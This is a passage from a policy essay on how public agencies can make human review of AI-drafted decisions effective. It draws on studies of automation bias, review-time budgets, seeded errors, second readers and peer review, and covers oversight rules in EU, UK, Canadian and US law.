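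Letting officials ask for advice when they want it looks like the weakest of the three protections. The physicians in the diagnosis trial could choose whether to consult ChatGPT, and about 70% did. Having the option can also discourage people from admitting doubt. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that effect even when the advice was wrong and people were paid for accuracy. Its participants were members of the public, but an official who would otherwise have passed a hard case to a colleague might react the same way.

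Having reviewers record a view first is therefore reasonable, but its benefit is unproven in public offices. It also takes little effort if the agency asks for only a short note. A Nevada referee could write down the outcome and the two facts that decided it right after the hearing, and the system could then release the draft.

### Why the helpful designs are unpopular

Participants in the 2021 meal experiment gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most, which is another reason not to choose a tool by how much staff like it.

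Staff complaints can still contain useful information. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, ran workshops in which specialists in psychology and computer science had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers. Many tried to check every answer, which left under 15 seconds for each, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were more positive about looking for the errors the AI was prone to and making sure borderline cases got a fair grade. They also wanted a clear role and a chance to talk to other reviewers. Reviewers who find the work pointless are unlikely to keep doing it well, though these preferences don't show that selective checking catches more errors.

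A design that users dislike does not necessarily work, either. Sivaraman's team also ran an experiment in which some doctors saw only the treatments that the AI advised against. Twenty-three participants said they would rather be told what to do, and the doctors who saw this display made the best choice least often.

### What the screen shows

*Show me the evidence* (2026) divides remedies for overreliance on AI into two kinds. One gets people to weigh the evidence themselves, and the other helps them understand the AI through explanations or signs of how certain it is. Much of the software that agencies can buy offers the second kind, which has a weaker record of reducing overreliance.

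Explanations often raise trust without improving people's ability to spot errors. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, concludes that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and can increase trust in wrong recommendations. Explanations made no difference to trust among the Dutch police officers described earlier. Buçinca and her colleagues suggest that people treat an explanation as a general sign of competence without examining its content.

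A confidence figure can help if it tends to be lower when the tool is wrong. Suppose a tool makes 50 errors in 1,000 drafts and marks 100 of the drafts as uncertain. If 30 of the errors are among those 100, a reviewer who concentrates on them will find that almost one in three is wrong. But the other 900 drafts still contain 20 errors, and she may read them less carefully because their confidence figures are high. If the errors are spread evenly, only five will be among the uncertain drafts, and the figure will mislead her about the rest. An agency can find out which kind of tool it has by running it on closed cases before staff see any confidence figures.

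Links to sources have better support, because they make checking quicker. In the Los Angeles study, students caught most of the tool's mistakes, although they accepted some on points that unaided students got right. The result can't be attributed to the links alone, because no group used the tool without them. As with the DBS summaries, links also lead only to what the tool found, and this tool retrieved either four or ten pages for each question. Students with the tool found 12 of the 19 cases with a faulty debtor address, one fewer than students without it. The difference is far too small to show that the tool did harm, but it does show that faster, more accurate work overall doesn't guarantee that reviewers catch more of every kind of defect.

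Sivaraman and colleagues tested whether showing several options protects discretion by making the official choose between them. In their study, 228 American critical care doctors chose treatments for difficult sepsis cases. A panel of five experts had already rated every possible choice.

| What the doctor saw | Chose a treatment the experts rated best | Result of always following the advice |
|---|---|---|
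| No AI advice | 47.1% | Not applicable |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Doctors did not do significantly better or worse with any of the displays than they did unaided, but they did significantly better with the single recommendation than with the list of treatments to avoid. Doctors who saw a single poor recommendation often chose a similar but better treatment. A few said the recommendation had made them reconsider the case, and one felt "like someone else was watching over me". Several doctors who saw multiple options found them confusing, and one complained about "opposing recommendations with similar confidence".

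This result is a reason not to assume that less direct advice protects judgment. However, the participants were expert doctors who knew they were in a study and took a median of 106 seconds a case. They were also more likely to choose exactly what the AI recommended, whether the advice was good or poor. The trial compared lists of treatments, so it doesn't show whether a written argument for each side would help a judge or a benefits officer.

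### Redesigning one workflow

Staff at the Los Angeles court have little time, and only 6% of debtors respond, so there is rarely an opponent to point out a mistake. At the students' average pace, checking all seven requirements covered in the study takes about 5.8 minutes without the tool and 4.3 minutes with it. A court that installed the tool and changed nothing else would get faster reviews, along with any overreliance the tool caused.

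In the redesign below, the tool finds evidence and the attorney judges whether it is good enough. The added times are rough estimates that the court would need to check in a pilot.

| Step | Added minutes per case | What it protects |
|---|---|---|
| Before the tool's answers appear, the attorney reads the complaint and the request, then notes whether the company sued in time and whether the amount is right | 1.0 | Her own judgment on two questions that can stop or reduce the award |
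| She opens the linked pages for the last payment and for the chain of companies that have owned the debt | 0.5 | Against a real citation that doesn't support the claim |
| She compares the exhibits listed in the file with the pages the tool searched | 0.5 | Against a document that the tool missed |
| She marks each requirement as met, not met or unclear, and gives one short reason for the closest call, whether or not she agrees with the tool | 0.5 | Her freedom to disagree or admit doubt without extra paperwork |

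The total is about 6.8 minutes, longer than the students took without any tool and 2.8 minutes more than staff have now. The court handles up to 30,000 of these requests a year, so the extra time could reach about 1,400 hours, most of one attorney's working year.

The staff time may still be worthwhile. Worledge and colleagues estimate that the court could be issuing more than a thousand erroneous judgments a year in these cases. If the new process stopped 600 of them, stopping each one would take a little over two hours of staff time, and some of the defendants would otherwise have had their wages garnished for a debt the company had no right to collect.

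The court could recover some of the time by checking less where errors are rarest. None of the 188 audited cases lacked a valid sworn declaration or proof that the debtor had agreed to the debt. Attorneys might save up to a minute per case if they checked those two requirements only in cases the tool flagged and in a random sample of the rest. But zero failures in 188 cases is still consistent with a failure rate of about 1.6%, or nearly 500 cases a year, and attorneys would catch the failures the tool missed only if they fell in the random sample.

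If the court could add only one of these steps, the comparison of exhibits is probably the best choice, because nothing else on the screen would reveal a missing document. The first step, in which attorneys write down their own view, takes the most work and has the least direct evidence behind it. The court could test that step by requiring it in a random half of cases for a few months and planting the same errors in both halves. It would then keep the step only if the attorneys who wrote down their view first caught more of the errors.

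## Staffing, authority and independent checks

Only the agency can give reviewers the extra minutes that the Los Angeles redesign requires, protect them from blame for overriding the tool, and catch mistakes that a reviewer and the tool both make. These safeguards can weaken, just as a reviewer's attention can.

### The review-time budget

Suppose an office uses an AI tool to draft 1,000 decisions a month, and a proper review takes 12 minutes. The office then needs 200 hours of review a month. If it has only 120, it should first try to find the other 80, which is about half of one full-time post. If it can't, it can cut each review to 7.2 minutes, review 600 cases fully and let the other 400 through unchecked, or accept only 600 cases a month.

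The table below assumes that 5% of drafts are wrong, that a full review catches 80% of errors, and that a 7.2-minute review catches 50%. It also assumes that the office can pick out 500 cases containing 38 of the 50 errors. It leaves out errors that reviewers introduce.

| Choice | Errors caught | Wrong decisions issued | Cases added to the queue each month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find 200 hours and review everything | 40 | 10 | 0 |
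| Review all 1,000 cases for 7.2 minutes | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| Fully review 600 cases picked at random | 24 | 26 | 0 |
| Fully review the 500 riskiest cases and 100 random others | 32 | 18 | 0 |
| Accept only 600 cases | 24 | 6 | 400 |

Short reviews of everything catch as many errors as full reviews of a random 600 if the short reviews catch 48% of errors. An office can measure its own catch rates by planting errors in reviews of both lengths. Limiting intake would leave 4,800 people waiting after a year, although it looks safest in the table.

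The US Patent Office provides good evidence on what happens when reviewers get less time. Its examiners get less time per application with each promotion. In one of the simplest fields, they get 19.7 hours at a junior grade and 10.2 at a senior one. Frakes and Wasserman (2014), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, followed individual examiners through these promotions, using data on 1.4 million applications. As an examiner's time roughly halved, her grant rate rose by 9 to 19 percentage points. Examiners also searched less for earlier inventions, and the patents they granted were cited less often by later patents, which suggests that the extra patents were weak.

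An examiner must grant an application unless she gives a reason for rejecting it, so applicants benefit when she runs out of time. An AI draft that takes effect unless the official changes it creates the same bias towards acceptance. The study compares examiners before and after promotion, and the most senior examiners also lose a supervisor's check on their work. But several of the promotions cut examiners' time without changing their supervision, so time is the more likely cause.

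### Choosing which cases get full review

An office can rank cases by the harm it expects from leaving each one unchecked:

expected harm = chance the draft is wrong × harm if it is wrong × chance nobody else catches it

Suppose 4% of draft refusals are wrong, each wrong refusal costs a family $5,000, and half of those families don't appeal. The expected harm is $100 per draft refusal. Now suppose 10% of drafts of another type overpay someone by $200, and nobody else would notice. The expected harm is $20 per draft. The refusals should get the full review, even though the tool makes fewer mistakes on them.

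Reviewers should still check some cases chosen at random from the rest. The ranking reflects what the office already knows, so if reviewers never open the cases ranked as safe, the office can't discover new errors there. Random selection also stops staff and applicants from learning which cases escape review.

A single month's sample gives only a rough estimate of the number of errors. If reviewers find two errors in 100 random cases, the office would estimate ten in the whole group of 500, but the true number could plausibly be from 1 to 35. Six months of similar results would narrow the range to about 5 to 17, not counting errors the reviewers missed. The software should draw the sample, because a supervisor with a backlog may be tempted to replace a long case with a short one.

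Rising caseloads can also reduce review time without an announced cut. The Board of Veterans' Appeals, which hears disputes over US veterans' benefits, decided 52,661 cases in 2017 and 85,288 in 2018. It still reported 94% accuracy, according to *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*, published by the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research. If an agency published the minutes available to review each case, readers could at least see the reduction as it happened.

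### A conference that limits its intake

Unlike benefits offices, which generally can't turn claimants away, a conference can turn away papers. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, introduced new rules for its 2027 meeting because AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. A polished paper is therefore weaker evidence that its authors understand the result, just as a polished ruling is weaker evidence that an official weighed the testimony.

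STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* limits each person to five submissions. Submissions are public and carry their authors' names, and both authors and reviewers may use AI if they disclose it. Each paper also needs a 20- to 30-minute video in which an author explains the work. AI can help with the slides, but the author must appear on screen and give the talk. If the authors miss the video deadline, STOC treats the paper as withdrawn.

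The cap limits how many papers each author can submit, but not the total. STOC lists 1,665 submissions, about twice as many as in each of the previous two years and more than the 1,200 to 1,600 the committee thought reasonable to expect. That is about 17 papers for each of the committee's 99 members, up from eight. The total might have been higher without the cap, but there is no way to tell by how much.

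The video requirement could weaken quickly. Watching every video once would take at least 555 hours, and STOC's *Author Video Instructions* don't require reviewers to watch any. Reviewers may also reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits. A nervous speaker who understands the proof could therefore fare worse than a confident one who has rehearsed an AI-written script.

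STOC's committee calls the rules experiments, but the results are not yet known. Authors will get decisions on 1 February 2027, according to the conference's *Call for Papers*. Even then, it will be hard to tell what the video added, because there is no comparison group. AISTATS, a machine learning and statistics conference, instead allows 12 papers per author, or three for authors without a previous acceptance at a major conference, and rejects any excess at random.

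A public office could borrow the idea behind the video by picking a few signed rulings at random each month and asking the official who signed each one to explain it to a colleague without looking at the AI's draft. This is only a plausible safeguard, but an official who can't say why a claimant lost probably hasn't reviewed the case.

### Authority to disagree and to stop the tool

Extra time won't help an official who expects trouble for overriding the tool. Under a protected-override rule, she faces no penalty for overriding it in good faith, even if she turns out to be wrong. Her appraisal counts accepting a wrong draft as heavily as replacing a right one. The agency should still tell her about her mistakes, because an office that introduces more errors than it catches won't improve without that feedback.

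No trial described here has tested this rule. It is a plausible remedy because officials respond to blame, as Kentucky's judges did when a recommendation shielded them from it. A single public rebuke can make the rule fail, regardless of the written policy. To detect this, an agency could check whether officials who override recommendations often and accurately get worse appraisals than their colleagues.

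If reviewers must give reasons for accepting advice as well as for overriding it, disagreeing no longer takes extra paperwork. The Board of Veterans' Appeals has adopted a version of this for advice from human reviewers. In 2023 the federal audit office recommended that the board monitor whether its judges corrected the errors quality reviewers found. By June 2024 the board required judges to state in writing whether they agreed with the feedback and whether they were fixing the error. The board therefore has a record whether judges accept or reject the feedback, but this doesn't show that their decisions have improved.

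Reviewers' written reasons easily turn into stock phrases. An agency can ask reviewers to note one fact from the file that supports the outcome, and have someone check a sample of these notes against the documents. Even a one-minute note on each of 600 cases takes ten hours, enough time to fully review 50 more cases, so the agency may want to ask for notes only on refusals and a random sample of the rest.

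The agency should also give a named person access to data from many cases and the authority to suspend the tool. Gaube and colleagues distinguish between overseeing single outputs as they appear and overseeing the system through data from many cases. A hotline worker in Allegheny County could correct one false score, but she could not see the pattern that would have exposed the fault. If no one has that access and authority, the agency risks making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so, which Gaube and colleagues warn against.

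It helps to set the conditions for suspending and restarting the tool in advance. For example, the agency could suspend it when the error rate in the random sample doubles, and restart it only after someone outside the team that runs it has tested the fix. Australia's Robodebt scheme shows why the restart condition matters. The department paused the online system in 2017, then resumed the scheme with its unlawful method unchanged.

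An agency loses the power to suspend the tool if it can no longer do the work without it. If an unaided decision takes 40 minutes, an office with 120 staff hours a month can decide only 180 of its 1,000 monthly cases, so its manager would be very reluctant to suspend the tool. The case for a suspension power is plausible but untested, and the power depends on keeping spare staff or having an agreement to borrow them.

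### Second readers

A second reader catches some of the errors the first one misses, but fewer than if their mistakes were unrelated, because people tend to miss the same things. If each reader misses 20% of errors and their mistakes are unrelated, both miss only 4%, so together they catch 96 of 100. Suppose instead that 80 of the 100 errors are easy and each reader catches 95% of them, while the other 20 are omissions and each reader catches 20%. One reader still catches 80 errors, but two catch only about 87. If the second reader works from the original file and so catches 60% of the omissions, the pair catches about 93.

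In the Australian state of Victoria, two radiologists read each breast-screening mammogram, and a third decides if they disagree. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, say it is unclear how much this reduces missed tumours. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, cite conflicting laboratory evidence on double reading. One study found that it helps people spot rare targets, and another found that it doesn't.

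A second reading loses most of its value if the second reader sees the first reader's answer, because she can then defer to her colleague instead of to the tool. The records will show two signatures and high agreement even if she never judged the case herself. Software can prevent this by hiding the first reader's decision and the AI's draft until she has entered her own decision.

In the largest test described here, second readers at the Board of Veterans' Appeals had no appreciable effect on how often veterans appealed or how often a court reversed the decision. For nearly 15 years, the board randomly sent 5% to 10% of its judges' draft decisions to a team of staff attorneys, who wrote to the judge about any legal error before the decision went out. *Quality review of mass adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) compared outcomes across nearly 600,000 cases. Because the selection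 was random, this evidence is nearly as good as a planned trial.

The likely explanation is a conflict of interest. The board used the same review to calculate the accuracy rate it reported to Congress, so every error the attorneys recorded made the board look worse. The board counted errors very leniently. SIEPR's *New research finds flaws in veterans' claims system* reports that the court sent back nearly three-quarters of the decisions that veterans appealed after the attorneys had passed them as error-free. People mostly appeal decisions they have reason to dispute, so this doesn't mean three-quarters of all approved decisions were wrong. But it is hard to reconcile with the board's claim of over 90% accuracy. David Ames, who once ran the review office and helped write the study, said its attorneys were producing "an essentially arbitrary number".

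An agency can avoid this by separating the people who correct errors from the people who report its performance. It should also let someone outside the agency define what counts as an error.

### Deliberation among colleagues

Food inspectors in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, did better with a form of review that produced no score. Ho and Becky Elias, who managed the county's food inspection programme, describe the trial in a 2016 essay. The researchers randomly assigned half the staff to spend one day a week for 16 weeks inspecting restaurants with a colleague. *Does Peer Review Work?*, the full study, explains that the two inspectors recorded violations separately and only then discussed their differences.

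The two inspectors visiting the same kitchen disagreed in nearly 60% of inspections. Those who took part went on to detect 17% to 19% more violations. Most of the increase came from inspectors who had rarely cited violations, so standards also became more alike across inspectors. The additional citations weren't necessarily correct, but this was a real trial in a public agency, and the county kept the practice.

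The order of the steps probably matters. If one inspector had announced her findings first, the other could have agreed, leaving little to discuss. Cost can also threaten this kind of review. In the late 1960s and early 1970s, police in Oakland, California, had officers with many complaints or violent incidents discuss them with senior colleagues. Aggression appeared to fall, but budget cuts ended the programme before anyone could establish a lasting effect. An office that can't spare a day a week could have two officials decide a few cases separately and discuss only those on which they differ.

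### Appeals and outside audits

Appeals bring in someone with a strong reason to find the mistake, but they help only the people who file them, and often late. Disputed veterans' claims took an average of seven years to resolve, according to SIEPR. In one quarter of 2016, an estimated 7% of the appeals that the benefits agency counted as resolved were closed because the veteran had died. An appeal is also less independent if the appeals body uses the same AI tool, because a tool that left a document out of its first summary could easily leave it out again.

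An agency learns from appeals only if it studies them. The federal audit office found that the court had sent back about 80% of the board decisions that veterans appealed over three years, often because the explanation was inadequate. The board had not fully analysed why its decisions were sent back.

That audit also shows what an outsider can add. The auditors could not verify the board's accuracy rate for two of the four years they examined, because the board had lost data and had no written procedure for the calculation. The board then changed how it calculates and stores the figure, but it refused to study whether its judges decide similar cases consistently, saying this could interfere with their independence. The audit describes one agency, so it can't show that auditing reduced errors. Auditors can usually only recommend changes, and they need the original records, including the AI's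 drafts, or they will be checking the agency's own summary of its performance.

### Planted threats at airports

Airports have made seeded errors part of daily work. With threat image projection, software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun or bomb to the picture of a passenger's bag, and the screener learns at once whether she caught it. Many countries require this practice. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that screeners at one European airport caught 88% of these images. At many airports under EU rules, a screener who falls below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before returning to work.

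A good score on planted threats doesn't guarantee good detection of real ones. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 95% among baggage screeners. That figure can't be compared directly with the 88%, which comes from a different test, but the gap is wide enough to make the routine score questionable.

Planting errors may improve attention as well as measure it. In one experiment, Becker and colleagues had students search a crowded screen for rare letters. Adding extra trials with known targets raised detection of the real targets from 68.0% to 75.6%, with no significant rise in false alarms. In another experiment, detection did not improve for a type of target that never appeared in the extra trials. Chen and Howe tested planted targets as a replacement for double reading, with less encouraging results. In their more realistic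 experiment, volunteers found more of the simulated tumours but also raised more false alarms, and the researchers decided against recommending a clinical trial.

These were laboratory tasks with lay volunteers, but the results are another reason for an office to plant omissions and count introduced errors. Planted targets made up at least a sixth of the images in Becker's experiments. An office that reviews 600 cases would have to add 120 planted ones to reach a sixth, which would take 24 hours. Adding 20 a month would take four hours and be enough for routine measurement, but perhaps not enough to keep reviewers alert.

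Planted errors lose their value when they look fake. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of their airport's test images. By the screeners' ratings, 34% of the images had a visible flaw, such as a weapon passing through another object, or showed an implausible scene, such as a gun on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for loose items in trays and 8% for bags. Screeners can learn to look for the flaw instead of the weapon. Similarly, a benefits reviewer might recognise a planted draft by its out-of-date claim number, so evaluators should ask reviewers afterwards which drafts they suspected were planted.

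### Keeping skills in use

Reviewers can keep in practice by regularly deciding cases without the tool. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that organisations deliberately preserve skills, rotate people to protect their attention and train them to recognise fatigue. They argue for these measures but don't test them, so the case for them is plausible at best. Nobody knows how many cases a reviewer needs to decide unaided to stay in practice.

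Randomly withholding a tool's advice to measure its influence can also give staff this practice. New staff need more unaided cases than experienced staff. Working in pairs can pass on skills too. In King County, colleagues learned from an inspector with 18 years' experience who would ask delis to take apart their meat slicers, which can look clean but harbour salmonella inside.

Rotation could mean alternating between hearings and draft review during a day, or moving to a different kind of case every few months. Short rotations rest reviewers' attention. With long rotations, a reviewer who moves on takes with her what she has learned about the tool's weak points. Rotation and unaided cases are both easy to cancel in a busy month, and unaided cases can become a formality if supervisors assign the simplest files.

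### Spending the 120 hours

The office with 120 hours could make time for most of these checks by fully reviewing fewer cases. The schedule assumes five reviewers and 40 minutes for each unaided decision.

| Activity each month | Hours |
|---|---|
| Full review of 400 cases chosen by expected harm | 80 |
| Full review of 80 cases chosen at random from the rest | 16 |
| Blind second reading of 40 cases | 8 |
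| 20 seeded errors | 4 |
| Extra time for 10 unaided cases | 5 |
| A weekly 20-minute meeting about disagreements | 7 |

The last four activities take 24 hours, which is enough time for another 120 full reviews. At a 5% error rate, those reviews would catch about five errors a month, so giving them up harms some claimants. But suppose the 480 cases that get full review contain 35 errors. If the reviewers' catch rate fell from 80% to 50% and nobody noticed, the office would miss about ten more errors every month.

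## What the law requires of a human reviewer

The main laws in Europe, Britain, Canada and the United States depend mostly on whether a capable person had the power to change the outcome. None of them sets a minimum review time or a minimum share of errors that a reviewer must catch, so an auditor has to work out from the records whether that person used the power. An office that plants errors and re-reviews a sample of its cases will know more about its reviewers than any of these laws require.

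### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or a law authorises the decision and provides suitable safeguards. Public bodies will usually need the third exception.

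Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities endorsed in 2018, an agency cannot avoid the article by having someone click "approve" on every decision. The guidelines call for a reviewer who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data.

The German credit agency SCHUFA relied on a different defence, telling a loan applicant that its clients made the actual decisions. SCHUFA calculates scores that predict whether people will repay a loan, and passes them to banks and other clients. The applicant, known in the case as OQ, was refused a loan after SCHUFA gave the lender negative information about her, and she asked what it was based on. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined the method, but kept the factors and their weights secret.

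The Court of Justice of the EU rejected this defence in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). The German court hearing the case had found that lenders drew "strongly" on the credit score supplied by the agency SCHUFA, and that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". On those facts, the Court of Justice held that calculating the score was itself the automated decision. Otherwise SCHUFA could say it decided nothing, and the bank could not explain a score it hadn't calculated.

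The judgment also matters to public bodies that rely on the third exception, for decisions authorised by law. Article 22 spells out a right to human intervention only for decisions based on contract or consent, but the Court of Justice of the EU held that a law authorising automated decisions must provide it too, along with the right to put one's case and challenge the result.

The ruling's reach is less clear. Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site, pointed out that the ruling rests on a factual finding about how banks used the score. The court also worried about a gap that arises when one organisation scores people and another decides. If an agency runs its own tool and its own official signs the decision, a court might simply ask whether the official's review was real.

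The finding that banks refused "almost all" low scorers is also only an agreement rate, and the banks might have refused many of those people without the score. To show that a score determines the outcome, an auditor should look for cases where the rest of the file supported the opposite decision, and check whether the official followed the score or the rest of the file.

Article 22 may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting it as part of a package to simplify EU digital law. An early compromise text among member states appeared to drop the rewrite, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a digital rights network. The member states settled their position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), but they still had to negotiate with the European Parliament (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital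 Omnibus*), so the existing Article 22 continued to apply.

### The overseer in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act's main duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in benefits, policing, asylum and the courts. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider, usually the developer, must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The design must also help them stay alert to the risk that they will trust the output too much or without thinking, which the article calls automation bias.

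Statutes rarely name a psychological bias, as this one does, but making reviewers aware of a bias is a weak remedy for it. Training in AI literacy did not protect the physicians in the diagnosis trial from faulty advice. A provider could plausibly claim that an on-screen warning satisfies this part of the article.

Article 14 also says that people must be able to oversee the system "effectively", which could demand much more. Gaube and colleagues judge effectiveness by whether oversight makes harm less likely or less severe. They describe three increasingly difficult ways to do this: taking over when the AI fails, catching its errors, and performing better together than either the person or the AI would alone. An auditor who applied the second standard would need the error-catch rate, and one who applied the third would also need a count of the errors that reviewers introduced.

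Article 26 covers the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the deployer must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The deployer must also monitor the system, suspend its use if there is reason to think that using it as instructed may pose a risk, and tell people when the system helps to make decisions about them.

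"Support" may be the most useful word here for an auditor, because it could cover the time a reviewer gets. But the article doesn't mention time, and it leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. It requires them to keep the system's logs for at least six months, but an office that wanted to confirm a slow decline in its catch rate would have to keep its records for much longer.

Lawmakers were more exact about remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this requirement for police, border and asylum work.

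### The exemption for summaries

An AI tool can be exempt from most of these duties if it performs only a narrow or preparatory task. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a tool that recommends whether to grant unemployment benefit is high-risk, and so is a chatbot that answers a case handler's legal questions about a particular claim. But a tool that only summarises medical reports for a benefits decision is exempt, provided the handler must review the relevant information in the reports.

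That condition assumes the behaviour that an auditor would want to test. A handler who trusts the summaries may stop opening the reports, and because the tool is exempt, Article 26 does not require its deployer to keep the logs that would show this.

The Commission consulted on the draft until 23 June 2026, according to *Essential Services Spotlight* (2026), a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald. The final wording may differ, so an agency should check it before relying on the exemption.

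### A later start

Articles 14 and 26 do not yet bind anyone. They were due to apply to benefits, policing and similar uses from August 2026, but the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. The amendment cites delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review.

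Some public bodies have even longer to comply. A high-risk system already in use when the duties begin is covered only if its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A benefits office that installs a tool in the autumn of 2027 and doesn't significantly change its design could therefore have almost three years before either article applies. The amendment also softened a separate duty on staff training. Organisations must now take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, whereas before they had to ensure a sufficient level of it.

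### Britain, Canada and the United States

Britain replaced its version of Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether human involvement is meaningful must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, and ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful.

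Failing the British test has different consequences from failing the EU one. In the EU, a sham review can make a decision unlawful. Britain now generally allows solely automated decisions, as long as the person receives information about the decision and can make representations, get a human to intervene, and contest it. Stricter conditions apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. The UK data protection regulator's guidance on AI, which predates the act, says that human involvement must be more than a "token gesture". Reviewers should weigh the recommendation, consider all the available information, and have the authority and competence to reject it.

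Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which dates from 2019 and was last revised in June 2025, binds federal departments and covers software that assists officials as well as software that replaces them. A department must complete and publish an impact assessment, which places the system at one of four levels according to how serious and reversible its effects are. The system may decide without a person at the two lower levels, but a human must make the final decision at the two higher ones. This approach is more transparent than requiring a signature on everything, but at the higher levels an official could still comply just by signing, unless someone checks what the official did.

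American federal agencies follow a memo that the White House budget office issued in April 2025. It treats AI as high-impact when its output is a "principal basis" for a decision with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them, train the operators, provide suitable human oversight and offer a way to appeal. They had a year to comply, though an agency's chief AI officer can waive particular requirements. A department could also argue that a tool that only gathers evidence isn't a principal basis for a decision, which makes the VA's "this piece has been satisfied" marker hard to classify.

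| Rule | What an auditor should ask for |
|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | The law that authorises automated decisions, if the agency relies on one; what reviewers opened; how often they departed from the tool when the file gave them reason to |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Names and training of overseers; their written power to override; cases per reviewer; logs; results of any seeded-error test |
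| UK Data (Use and Access) Act | Evidence that reviewers weighed the recommendation; notices sent to claimants; what happened when someone asked for human intervention |
| Canada's directive | The published impact assessment and the reasons for its level; the point in the process where a person decides |
| US federal memo | The list of high-impact uses and waivers; tests from before launch; monitoring results; outcomes of appeals |

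None of these rules covers Nevada's appeals tool, because the American memo applies only to federal agencies. Federal law requires states to offer people who are denied unemployment benefits a fair hearing before an impartial tribunal, but Congress wrote that requirement long before AI could draft a tribunal's rulings.

### Green's case against oversight rules

The policy scholar Ben Green argues that rules of this kind can do harm. For *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. Green cites evidence that people do this job badly, because they follow wrong advice, reject right advice and can add biases of their own. Yet he argues that an oversight rule lets an agency justify adopting a tool that would be unacceptable on its own by saying that a person will catch its mistakes.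 When someone criticises the tool, the agency and the vendor can then point to that person instead of having to defend the tool itself.

*Why Avoid Generative Legal AI Systems?* (Gultekin-Várkonyi, 2026) raises a similar concern about lawyers and judges. It argues that the guarantees in Article 22 and Article 14 may remain "largely formal" when an AI tool writes fluently and its users rely on it too much. A lawyer in the case pointed out the false quotations in the withdrawn New Jersey opinion, though the paper credits Judge Neals with detecting them. This makes the opinion a better example of the problem, because the judge did not catch the errors himself.

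The first step of Green's argument is too strong as a general claim. Hotline staff in Allegheny County compensated for many wrong scores, and the Wisconsin judges made better bail decisions than their tool would have alone. But most of the bail judges in Angelova's study did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Oversight works in some offices and fails in others, so a law shouldn't presume that it works, which is enough to support Green's conclusion.

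Green proposes that before adopting a tool, an agency should have to show first that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision, and then that people can oversee it as planned. The public and its representatives would review both justifications, and the agency could not adopt the tool without approval. Under this proposal, Nevada's employment department would have to publish the tool's error rate for each type of appeal and show how many faulty drafts its referees caught in a trial. Canada's impact assessments and the American tests before launch meet part of this standard, but neither requires proof that reviewers catch errors.

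Advance approval has weaknesses too. Reviewers in a trial may have more time and motivation than they will two years later. In the Home Office's asylum pilot, specialists had also already removed the bad summaries. An approval based on such a trial should expire unless the agency repeats the test under ordinary conditions. Requiring approval could also delay tools that would do better than slow or inconsistent officials, who never had to prove their own accuracy.

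### The named official and the moral crumple zone

Defenders of oversight rules can reply that a named reviewer is useful even if she catches few errors. The claimant can question her, and an appeal body can ask for her reasons. She can't answer that the computer decided. If nobody signs the decision, responsibility may be divided so widely among the vendor, the programmers and the managers that no one answers for a wrong refusal.

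This is a good reason to have a responsible person, but it doesn't show that reviewing every case prevents mistakes. A claimant can have a right of appeal even if no person reviews the initial decision, which is roughly what Britain now provides for solely automated decisions. The responsible person could also be the manager who chose the tool and set the caseload, who has far more influence over the tool's errors than a reviewer does.

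In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, the part that buckles in a crash to protect the driver. As the nearest human, the operator can take the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the reputation of the technology and the people who built it.

One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measured airspeed, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots responded wrongly and stalled the aircraft. An account that stopped at pilot error would have missed the role of automation, which had left pilots with little practice in flying by hand at that altitude and then returned control to them when the airspeed sensors had failed.

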